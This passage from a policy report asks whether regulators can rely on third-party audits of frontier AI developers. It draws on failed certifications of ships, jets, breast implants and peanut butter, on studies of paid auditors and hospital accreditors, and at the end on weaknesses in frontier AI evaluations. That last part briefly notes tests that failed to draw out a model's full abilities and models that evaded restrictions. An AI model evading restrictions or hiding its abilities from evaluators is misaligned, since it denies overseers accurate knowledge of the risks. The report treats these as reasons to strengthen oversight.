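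By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. By 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and Trahan would have to reintroduce it.

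The most important change for recognition is that the clause on state laws would become a "floor", so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline with this change on 19 November. She has not released the full text. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing, audits and disclosure that will also have a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

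A federal floor would make deemed compliance useful for the first time. If Congress required yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois kept its own act, a developer would face two regimes with nearly the same requirements. The Illinois agency could then list the federal regime so that a single audit satisfied both. Industry would still prefer a single rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that the real question is whether there is a harmonised national approach. Alan Butler of EPIC replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

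A floor also needs someone to decide which law is more protective, which is not always obvious. Illinois requires an auditor with competence in frontier model safety but does not license auditors. The FRONTIER Act would license IVOs, but only for the largest developers. For a developer with $600 million in revenue, the Illinois audit and the federal yearly audit would be almost identical, so its lawyers could argue that the state audit adds nothing and must give way.

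## Where has accepting outside certificates failed?

Nobody knows yet how well the audits in the American frontier AI laws will work, since the first, in Illinois, are not due until 2028. Other industries have relied on outside certificates for decades. When people died or were hurt, official investigators sometimes worked out what the auditors had seen and what the regulator had stopped checking. Four of these cases involved a cargo ship, a business jet, breast implants and peanut butter. We know about them because something went wrong, so they can show how recognition fails but not how often.

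### Ships: the Alternate Compliance Program

The US Coast Guard is responsible for seeing that American cargo ships meet federal safety rules. Under its Alternate Compliance Program, it lets private classification societies do much of the inspecting. These societies write technical rules for ships and send surveyors to check that ships follow them. They also audit the safety management systems that the international ISM Code requires ship operators to have. Coast Guard inspectors still make a yearly oversight examination.

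The societies' rules did not fully match American law, so each society had a "US Supplement" that listed the American requirements missing from its rules and from international conventions. The supplement also explained how the Coast Guard interpreted points that the conventions leave to each country. A ship that met both the society's rules and the supplement should have satisfied a Coast Guard inspector as well.

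On 1 October 2015 the steamship El Faro, which was enrolled in the programme, sank near the Bahamas, close to the eye of Hurricane Joaquin. All 33 people aboard died. Admiral Paul Zukunft, the head of the Coast Guard, responded to the investigation in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017). He thought the captain's decision to sail so near a Category 3 hurricane was by far the most prominent factor in the sinking. But he also blamed the operating company, which had deliberately stopped helping its captains plan around storms. Its operations manual left heavy-weather planning entirely to the captain, which Zukunft considered inconsistent with the basic aims of the ISM Code.

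An auditor could have found that weakness by reading the manual. But according to the National Academies' *Strengthening U.S. Coast Guard Oversight and Support of Recognized Organizations* (2021), the classification society did not flag the inadequacies in the operator's system when it checked the system against the code. Investigators also concluded that several factors in the loss related to the ship's physical condition and might have been detected by a thorough survey. A better survey might have given the crew a sounder ship, though it would not have changed the captain's route.

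Zukunft criticised the American Bureau of Shipping, which classed 92% of the American deep-draft fleet, more strongly than he did any other outside body. He wrote that the bureau had failed on multiple occasions to find or resolve longstanding faults, and that the Coast Guard had failed to oversee it adequately.

According to the National Academies, the Coast Guard had no formal procedure for assessing the societies' work and no way to hold them to account for poor inspections. It had abolished the post of liaison officer to the societies in 2012. When its inspectors found a fault on a ship in the programme, they reported it to the society but did not enter it in the Coast Guard's own database. The next inspector had to search both sets of records and rely on the society to have kept its own complete. The Coast Guard therefore had no easy way to count how often a society had missed a fault.

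The supplements had also become harder to use. Six societies took part in the programme, according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*. Zukunft noted that their supplements were inconsistent, existed in several versions and had not been regularly updated, and that they had created "more confusion than clarity". They were also less necessary, because international rules had come to include most of the American requirements. The investigating board wanted to abolish the supplements, but Zukunft chose to replace them with a single one focused on critical systems.

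The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, went further, concluding that the programme did not ensure that ships met the required standards and that many enrolled ships were probably in substandard condition (The Maritime Executive, *NTSB Releases its Final Report on the El Faro Tragedy*). It had found similar problems 32 years earlier, when the Marine Electric sank off Virginia and only three of the 34 people aboard survived (NTSB, 2017). The Commandant at that time refused to condemn the whole system of delegation over one ship's poor surveys. Zukunft took the same position in 2017, but he added that the Coast Guard now relied far more heavily on outside bodies and that programmes like this one had gone from an option to a necessity. The Coast Guard learned how badly it was supervising the societies only after it could no longer easily do without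 them.

After the sinking, the Coast Guard created a division in July 2018 to oversee the societies, and it began posting coordinators to its local offices. It can now require a society to investigate its own quality system when the society's work looks poor, and it did so about six times a year from 2018 to 2020. It also started auditing the societies directly, and had done four audits by the time of the National Academies' review. It gives extra attention to the tenth of the fleet it considers riskiest. The database had hardly improved, though, and Coast Guard staff still attended audits of safety management systems only as observers, generally when they already had concerns.

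### Business aircraft: a regulator two steps away

In 1999, about 16 government inspectors oversaw the 121 Canadian organisations certified to fly business aircraft. Transport Canada, the regulator, estimated that this cost $1 million to $1.5 million a year and wanted to use the staff on riskier kinds of flying. Business aviation had a good safety record, so from January 2003 Transport Canada let the Canadian Business Aviation Association, which also lobbies for the operators, certify them based on their safety management systems.

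The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A07A0134* describes how the association certified operators. An operator chose and hired an auditor from the association's list. The auditor assessed the operator's system and sent the association the cover sheet of the audit report, and the association then issued the certificate. The association did not review the auditors' work or attend audits. It did not believe it could force operators to meet its standards, and expected them to do so voluntarily as the industry's safety culture matured.

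Transport Canada and the association had foreseen the danger. In joint studies before the handover, they had proposed that the association check its auditors' work and that Transport Canada audit the association. The association never set up its checks. Transport Canada began its first assessment in 2006 and reported in May 2007 that the association was not adequately monitoring its auditors. The association responded with a plan that included changing a heading in its manual from "Quality Assurance" to "Quality Monitoring". Transport Canada rejected the plan as too vague, but closed the assessment on 21 September 2007 without receiving a better plan and did not record why.

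Seven weeks later, on 11 November, a jet belonging to the charter company Jetport landed about seven feet short of the runway at Fox Harbour, Nova Scotia. Its landing gear hit the edge of the runway and collapsed. All ten people aboard survived, two of them with serious injuries.

Jetport had flown the aircraft, a Bombardier Global 5000, for three weeks. It was larger than the company's other jets, and in the landing position the pilot's eyes were 17.2 feet above the wheels, about five feet more than in the Challenger the crew knew. Because the runway was short, the crew aimed to touch down in its first 500 feet, as they always had there. The same approach in the Challenger would have cleared the runway edge. Jetport's procedures also let pilots drop below the normal glide path to land early, contrary to the manufacturer's advice.

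A proper risk assessment of the new aircraft would probably have identified these points, and a safety management system is meant to make a company carry one out. Jetport's managers had discussed the Global 5000 but had documented no assessment. The company's risk profile rated every item low without explaining how. The auditor still marked all 17 items on the safety management checklist as compliant, including three that applied only to repeat audits. This auditor had now accepted essentially the same manual three times in three years. The association issued the certificate on 19 October, 23 days before the accident.

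The investigators concluded that Jetport's lack of a working safety management system had contributed to the accident, and that dividing oversight between the regulator, the association and the operator had let the poor risk assessment go unnoticed. Jetport had brought in a larger and less familiar aircraft under a manual it had written for another operation. Similarly, an AI developer whose management system passed an audit with one model may use the same system for a far more capable one.

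The association started to observe its auditors at work in 2009. It was also planning deadlines by which operators would have to have a working system, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A09-05*. In March 2010, before the association could adopt the deadlines, the government announced that it would take back certification, which it did on 1 April 2011. Canada continued to regulate through safety management systems, and new regulations made them compulsory for these operators in 2014, but the association no longer had a role in certifying them.

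### Breast implants: a system that passed and a product that didn't comply

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. The EU's directive on medical devices required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. Public authorities relied on that approval and did not have to approve the implants themselves before women received them. In 2010 French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial rather than medical-grade silicone.

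Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. Because PIP was insolvent, she sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* describes her claim for €40,000 and for any later losses, on the ground that TÜV Rheinland had not inspected adequately. According to the judgment, the certifier visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The German federal court asked the EU's highest court whether the directive required the certifier to do these things.

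The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 16 February 2017 that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or a manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take steps to make sure that the manufacturer met the directive, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*.

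The second part of the ruling helps patients less than it may seem to. A certifier that doesn't have to inspect the product or the purchase records will seldom find evidence that either is false, particularly if the manufacturer is hiding it. Business records would have been a natural check, since a factory that sells more implants than its purchases of medical silicone could fill suggests that it is using another filler.

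The Court also held that a notified body's role is to protect the people who receive the device, but it left national courts to decide whether those people can claim damages from the certifier (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). National courts had already disagreed before the ruling. According to The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it. German courts had so far rejected such claims.

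The EU closed much of the gap in April 2017, when it adopted a new Medical Device Regulation that it had been negotiating for years. The regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices or of the production process. The ruling therefore describes what the old directive required. It is still a useful warning to any regulator that relies on a management audit, because auditors do not have to do checks that the scheme's rules leave out.

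### Peanut butter: a top score in the middle of a contamination problem

In the fourth case it was mainly customers who relied on the certificate. The Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut paste and other ingredients to food manufacturers from several plants, including ones in Blakely, Georgia, and Plainview, Texas. Its auditor was AIB International, a Kansas food inspection company. Supermarket News reported that Kellogg's chief executive told Congress his company had relied on AIB's favourable audits of the Georgia plant in 2007 and 2008.

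Investigators traced the outbreak to the company's products. It made at least 691 people ill (CIDRAP News, *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients*, 2009), and officials linked at least nine deaths to it.

Food Engineering reported the auditor's account. In early 2008, seven tests at the peanut company came back positive for salmonella. The company tested again, got negative results and shipped the product. In March, an inspector from the auditor, AIB, visited the Blakely plant and recorded that the technical manager had left, the head of cleaning had taken over, and workers were cutting through walls to rearrange the production lines. He noted that the building work should not affect the peanut butter operations. AIB scored the plant 910 out of 1,000, which it calls "superior". A month later, a second audit firm gave it 91 out of 100.

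It is unclear whether the inspector ever saw the positive tests. AIB's audits were supposed to review a supplier's test results, a Kellogg spokeswoman said in Perishable Pundit, and Kellogg was still trying to find out whether this one had. The supplier had sent Kellogg written results that showed no salmonella. Retesting until a result comes back clean is a poor safeguard because salmonella is spread unevenly in food, so a second sample can easily miss it.

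Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and had refused to buy from it. Those auditors worked for the buyer, while AIB's worked for the plant. Bart Stupak, who chaired the House subcommittee that investigated, saw an "obvious and inherent conflict of interest" in AIB working for the plant it audited, according to Medical Xpress' *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (2009). This one comparison cannot prove that payment explains the difference in results, because Nestlé also visited in different years and may have had stricter standards. Statistical evidence would be needed to show whether auditors are generally lenient towards plants that pay them.

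The company's executives refused to testify. The subcommittee published internal emails, and the FDA opened a criminal investigation after finding that the company had released products that had tested positive for Salmonella, according to CIDRAP News' *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak*. In 2015 a court sentenced the company's president, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

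The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011, requires most food plants to analyse their hazards and write plans to prevent them, and FDA inspectors can read those plans. The act also created a certification programme for foreign suppliers. Auditors in that programme must arrive unannounced and must immediately notify the FDA of any condition that could cause a serious risk to public health. AIB's inspector worked under no such rule, so even if he had found the positive tests, he might have told only the company that was hiding them.

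### Separating the causes

A regulator that wants to avoid these failures needs to know which of four things went wrong, because each calls for a different remedy.

**The standard left something out.** Jetport is the clearest example. Besides the association's auditor, two well-known audit organisations assessed its management systems three times between 2004 and 2007, and their last audit recorded that the company had a formal safety management system. The standard they used required only some documentation of such a system and did not specify what a satisfactory one contains, so an auditor could apply it faithfully and pass a company that had little else. Omissions like this are the easiest cause of failure to discover in advance, since anyone can read a standard before accepting certificates under it. The Coast Guard's supplements show that the regulator then has to keep its list of omissions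 up to date.

**Certification can fail because the auditor misses a problem or because the client hides it.** At Jetport, the auditor saw the flawed risk profile and did not question it. The investigators attributed this to a poor understanding of safety management systems, which better training and observed audits might have corrected. Training would have helped less at PIP, where the client hid the problem and the certifier needed the power and the duty to arrive without notice, take samples and read the purchase records. The peanut audits may have failed for either reason. A regulator needs to know which it was to choose a remedy, but the certificate looks the same in both cases.

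TÜV Rheinland's certification of the breast implant maker PIP was too narrow. It covered the company's quality system, but the gel in its implants harmed patients. A wider audit would have included product tests, as the EU now requires. A certificate that leaves out an AI developer's research division has the same weakness.

**The regulator stopped looking.** Zukunft wrote that the loss of the El Faro was not due to a lack of standards or requirements. The same could be said of Fox Harbour, where the joint studies had described the necessary checks years earlier. This is probably the most serious of the four causes, because a regulator that keeps looking has a chance to catch the other three. Transport Canada's failure was worse than the Coast Guard's. The Coast Guard lacked the procedures and records to see how the societies were performing, whereas Transport Canada had found the weakness,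 rejected the proposed remedy and closed the file.

### Direct inspection also fails

Supporters of outside certificates can fairly point out that government inspectors also miss faults. During the El Faro inquiries, investigators learned of several ships in the Alternate Compliance Program that had serious safety faults despite passing both the classification society's survey and the Coast Guard's oversight examination. The National Academies link such failures to gaps in training and knowledge. Inspectors had to know several societies' supplements, for instance, and examine old ships with steam engines, which few of them would have encountered elsewhere.

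So taking inspections back from the societies would not have been enough. But the inspectors who eventually found those faults also worked for the Coast Guard, on a small team of experienced "traveling inspectors" who made special visits to the ships. They probably had more skill and time than their colleagues, and delegation can erode both. Zukunft admitted that the Coast Guard had not kept up its proficiency in overseeing outside bodies, and after the sinking it had to set up a new course to teach its own staff how to inspect a steam plant.

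## Do certificates and paid audits predict safe conduct?

Accident investigations show how a certificate can fail, but a regulator also needs to know how much safer certified firms usually are. The best evidence comes from workplace injuries, because thousands of firms hold safety certificates and governments count injuries at both certified and uncertified firms. Economists have also run an experiment on auditors, and Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has sent inspectors to a sample of the hospitals that private bodies had already approved.

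### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing health and safety at work before ISO 45001, which builds on it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 required procedures and left most targets to the company's managers. If certified workplaces have fewer injuries, certification may have made them safer, or safe workplaces may be more likely to seek a certificate.

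Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tried to separate the two explanations in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* by combining certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, reports in its summary, *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, that each additional injury case was associated with a 21% lower chance of certifying.

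The researchers estimated the effect of certification by matching certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to certify, and comparing how injuries changed in the two groups. If cases fell from ten a year to seven at a certified site and from ten to nine at its match, the estimated effect would be a fall of two cases a year. By this measure, certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

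Matching can only adjust for differences that are recorded in the data. If a new manager hires a safety engineer and applies for a certificate in the same year, and the data don't include the hire, the effect of the engineer's work will be attributed to the certificate. The sample was also fairly small, at roughly 300 according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*.

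Danish data are less favourable. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified group's rate of severe accidents was 14% lower than the uncertified group's two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it, so the gap barely changed. The researchers also found no fall in reportable accidents of all kinds. The certified workplaces may always have been safer, or they may have improved while preparing for the audit.

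The Danish result may be more favourable to certificates than it looks. Under a 2001 law, certified companies in Denmark skipped the labour inspectorate's initial inspection, so the study probably compared them with companies that faced more government inspection. If so, the certified companies lost some official supervision without becoming more dangerous.

Several Canadian provinces run a certification programme called the Certificate of Recognition. McLeod and Macpherson (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification*, matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones. Injuries that kept people off work fell 14% more at the certified firms. But disabling injuries, which in Alberta also include cases where the worker moves to lighter duties, fell only 3% more. Some certified firms may have become better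 at finding light work for injured people, which shortens absences but does not prevent accidents.

Macpherson and colleagues compared 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 uncertified firms from 2009 to 2020. Lost-time injuries fell 28% more at the certified firms, but injuries without lost time did not fall any faster. The gains were in construction and among larger firms, and the researchers warn that unmeasured differences between firms that chose certification and those that didn't may explain some of them.

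A different Ontario programme produced nearly the reverse pattern. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms for 48 months and found only limited evidence of an overall fall in injuries. When COVID-19 claims were excluded, participating manufacturers had a 19% greater reduction than similar firms outside the programme, but construction and health care companies had no apparent benefit. Since two programmes in one province helped different industries, the effect of a certificate in an unstudied industry is hard to predict.

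Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers and found that safety and profitability improved after certification. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that a fault in one step spreads quickly to the next. This is encouraging for frontier AI, which arguably fits that description, though the study covered only manufacturers.

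If a regulator only wants to decide which firms to inspect first, it may not matter whether certificates make firms safer or merely attract safe ones, since it can sensibly inspect certified firms later in either case. But once a certificate brings fewer inspections, firms that want to avoid inspectors have a reason to get one, and the certified group may no longer be safer than the rest.

### Firms that hold a certificate without applying the standard

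Researchers found that plants certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, did not as a whole differ significantly from uncertified plants in environmental performance. Certified plants that applied the standard thoroughly did perform better, but those that applied it poorly did no better than uncertified ones. A regulator cannot tell these two groups of certified plants apart by the certificate alone.

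The security standard ISO/IEC 27001, to which all five large American AI developers are certified, is even harder to assess. There seems to be no comparably sound study of whether it reduces security breaches. Such a study would be difficult because a company may not discover a data theft for months, if ever, whereas a factory usually notices a worker's broken arm the same day. Companies with better monitoring also record more breaches, and companies with valuable secrets are more likely both to seek certification and to be attacked. The belief that certification makes the theft of model weights less likely therefore rests on the standard's controls being sensible, not on measured results.

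### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

The most informative study of auditors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants.

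For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The remaining plants kept the old system, and the researchers measured pollution in both groups.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report an excessive reading as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations.

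The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the repeat measurements, because the researchers introduced them together. Pollution is also unusually easy to check. Two engineers who sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar numbers, but auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a risk assessment is good enough.

Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions, which leave auditors room for discretion. One auditing company did all the audits, at suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male. Who paid was not decided at random, so suppliers that paid for their own audits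 may really have had fewer violations. The finding on earlier visits suggests that a certifier that sends the same people every year may under-report violations.

In Denmark, certifiers competed for clients while their certificates replaced a government inspection. *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark* (Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen, 2010) describes five certifiers, some of which cut prices so far that audit quality suffered. Some companies switched certifier to get a less strict audit. In several cases, inspectors who came after an accident or as part of a campaign ordered a certified company to fix a violation or stop work.

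Hendriksen had seen certifiers at work as a lead assessor for the Danish accreditation body, but the paper does not count how often the events it describes happened. It also credits certification with providing at least one audit a year, far more often than the inspectorate visits.

Auditors may also earn money by advising the firms they audit. Some of Medicare's private accreditors sold hospitals mock surveys, which are rehearsals for the accreditors' own inspections. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2026) notes that accreditors often provided paid consulting just before an accreditation survey. Mock surveys can improve a hospital, but they give the accreditor a financial reason not to fail a client it has just prepared.

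Paid audits can be worthwhile. The workplaces in the American study of OHSAS 18001 were also clients of their certifiers, and their injuries still fell. One likely difference is that a company that volunteers for a safety certificate may want help improving, while the Gujarat plants had to buy an audit by law and had good reason to want a cheap and favourable one. A developer that must pay for an audit, as Illinois will require from 2028, is more like the Gujarat plants in this respect.

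### How often hospital accreditors miss serious problems

Hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions to receive Medicare payments. They can be inspected by the state or accredited by a private body that CMS has approved, and CMS treats accredited hospitals as meeting the conditions. In fiscal year 2021, 82% of participating hospitals used accreditation, most of them through the Joint Commission.

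CMS tested the accreditors by having state inspectors survey a sample of facilities again within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found. If they found a serious deficiency, meaning a breach of a whole condition of taking part in Medicare, CMS looked for a comparable finding in the accreditor's report, even one the accreditor had rated less serious. If there was none, CMS counted the survey as a miss.

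The agency calls the result the disparity rate. It is the number of surveys with at least one miss divided by the total number of repeat surveys:

disparity rate = surveys in which the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all repeat surveys

The latest published miss rate for hospitals is 45%, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). It is based on 18 misses in 40 surveys between October 2019 and March 2020, when the pandemic halted the programme. In fiscal 2019, the last full year, the rate was 42%, or 42 misses in 99 surveys. With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. CMS did no repeat surveys in fiscal 2021 and intends to cover 2022 to 2024 in its next report.

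The official rate's denominator includes facilities where state inspectors found nothing serious, so the rate does not show how likely an accreditor was to miss a serious problem that existed. The last column of this table leaves those facilities out.

| Type of facility, fiscal 2019 | Repeat surveys | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed one | Disparity rate | Misses as a share of surveys with a serious deficiency |
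|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access (small rural) hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Accreditors of home health agencies have a much lower disparity rate than accreditors of hospitals, but they missed a similar share of the cases where state inspectors found something serious. Their rate is lower because the inspectors found serious problems at fewer agencies. CMS explains that most home health services take place in patients' homes, so the inspectors don't examine a building, and buildings have been the main source of serious findings elsewhere.

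The accreditors have fair objections to these figures. CMS assumes that a problem the state found was already there when the accreditor visited, up to 60 days earlier, but a fire door can break in that time. The calculation also gives no credit for partial agreement. In early fiscal 2020, the Joint Commission's disparity rate for psychiatric hospitals was 100%, although some of its findings matched the state's in each of the five surveys. CMS also does not count serious problems that the accreditor found and the state missed, so the rate cannot show which of the two inspects better. CMS warns that a high rate does not necessarily mean the accreditor's work is unsatisfactory.

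Even so, a regulator cannot treat accreditation as proof that a hospital has no serious problem, whether or not the accreditors did their work honestly. State inspectors found a serious problem in 48 of the 99 accredited hospitals they visited in fiscal 2019.

CMS will stop using the method that produced these figures when its rule *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026) takes effect on 16 June 2027. Officials will then watch accreditors during their surveys instead of repeating the surveys afterwards, which the American Hospital Association (AHA) describes as a way to reduce the burden on providers. A "process disparity rate" will replace the old measure. The rule also restricts paid consulting, including mock surveys, and requires accreditors to use Medicare's conditions as their minimum standard.

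Observation removes the 60-day gap, since both teams see the same building on the same day. But accreditors who know that an official is watching will probably be more careful, so the new rate may reflect their best work rather than their usual practice. The Gujarat engineers, like the old state surveyors, worked after the auditors had left, so their figures were a good test of ordinary practice. Losing that test matters because CMS (2026) also reports that some accreditors warned facilities of coming surveys or let them choose periods when none would take place.

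### What random government inspections achieve

California provides a good test of government inspections because its workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Harvard Business School's announcement, reprinted in Capital & Main's *Study*, calls this the first evaluation of a "clinical trial" of the state's random inspections. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries over the following four years, and the cost of injuries was 26% lower. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put companies out of business.

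The same three researchers later evaluated a federal programme that sends inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. On average, each randomly assigned inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. Two trials with nearly the same result are stronger evidence than any of the certification studies, in which companies chose whether to take part.

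The 20% reduction associated with certification in the American study is larger than the roughly 9% for an inspection, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 20% may include improvements that the companies would have made anyway, and a certificate means yearly audits, while an inspection may be a single visit. Inspections also reach companies that would never have volunteered for certification. A fair test would assign certification at random, which is hard to do with a voluntary scheme.

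### Which findings could carry over to AI developers

Of this evidence, the findings on payment probably apply best to frontier AI. Auditors are reluctant to lose clients even in a small market, and may be more reluctant there. If only half a dozen companies buy frontier AI audits, one of them may provide a large part of an auditor's income and be hard to replace. The Gujarat remedy would have to change. Random assignment works less well if only two or three firms have the expertise, because each will soon be assigned the same developer again. A central fund and repeat checks would still be possible.

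Repeating an audit is worthwhile even when there are too few firms for meaningful statistics. CMS does not report a disparity rate for an accreditor with fewer than five surveys, and a frontier regulator might have only five or six developers to examine. The regulator could still send a second team to read the same records as the certifier and look for anything the certifier missed. If that team found that a developer had released a model without the risk review it promised in its framework, the regulator would learn something important about both the developer and the certifier.

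The selection effect is unlikely to help regulators here. Among thousands of American workplaces, certified ones tended to be safer than the rest. But the five large American developers all report that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, so a regulator cannot use the certificate to identify the most careful. The ISO 14001 result suggests looking at how thoroughly each company applies the standard, which may vary widely.

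The injury results are the hardest to apply to AI developers. Certificates and inspections reduced harms such as falls and cuts, which happen often enough that managers can see each month whether their changes are working. A frontier developer may never have had a catastrophe to learn from. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had wrongly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. An AI developer could likewise reduce everyday incidents, such as rude answers or leaked customer data, without getting better at preventing a model from helping to make a weapon.

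Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would provide little evidence about whether certification works. Suppose six developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that all six get through ten years without one is about 55%. If certification halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to about 74%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be likely either way.

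A regulator could study more frequent events instead, such as attempted thefts of model weights, safety tests that a team skipped, or cases where a model evaded a restriction. These counts are useful only if someone other than the developer checks them. A company with a good monitoring system may report more incidents than a careless one, and a company that knows the regulator will compare the numbers has a reason to report fewer. In Gujarat, the regulator learned that the reported figures were unreliable only because engineers repeated the measurements.

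## Which risks of frontier AI can a certificate miss?

Better payment rules and repeat checks can make auditors more honest, but an honest auditor still examines only what the standard covers. Suppose a certifier sends the imaginary developer a competent team that reads the records closely and reports everything it finds. The team could still leave without an opinion on whether the newest model can help someone build a weapon, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not require one.

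Most of the recent evidence on such gaps concerns Anthropic, partly because the company publishes long accounts of its own failures and lets outsiders review some of them. The evidence therefore does not show that Anthropic is less safe than developers that publish less.

### Dangerous capabilities

A developer chooses its own tests and pass marks, and the auditor confirms that it used them. If the imaginary developer's framework requires a biological weapons test before each release, the auditor would ask for the test plan, the results and the signed release decision. The auditor would not have to judge whether the test questions resemble real weapons work or whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

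A certificate can miss risks when a developer's tests are poor, even if its records are perfect. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", where an eval is a test of a model. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to the company, results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and a model that handles the first message of a conversation well may respond inappropriately by the fifth. A developer could therefore document ten thousand single-question tests without learning how its model behaves in longer conversations.

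Testers can also fail to get a model to show its full ability. The blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a case from the model's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a release. In one test, Anthropic drew out the model's ability so incompletely that it had less confidence in the result, and it had no other test to rely on. An auditor would have no grounds to report a nonconformity, since the company ran the test and recorded its doubts.

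Some tests have become too easy. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research have saturated. Once models score near the top of a test, it no longer shows the limits of their abilities, and the developer has to rely on softer evidence.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined some of that softer evidence in May. Anthropic had concluded in February that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, citing a survey of its staff's use of the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own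 tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

A certification auditor might well have caught the miscounted answer by comparing the summary with the survey forms, but it takes a researcher to recognise that the survey could not support the conclusion even with the answers counted correctly.

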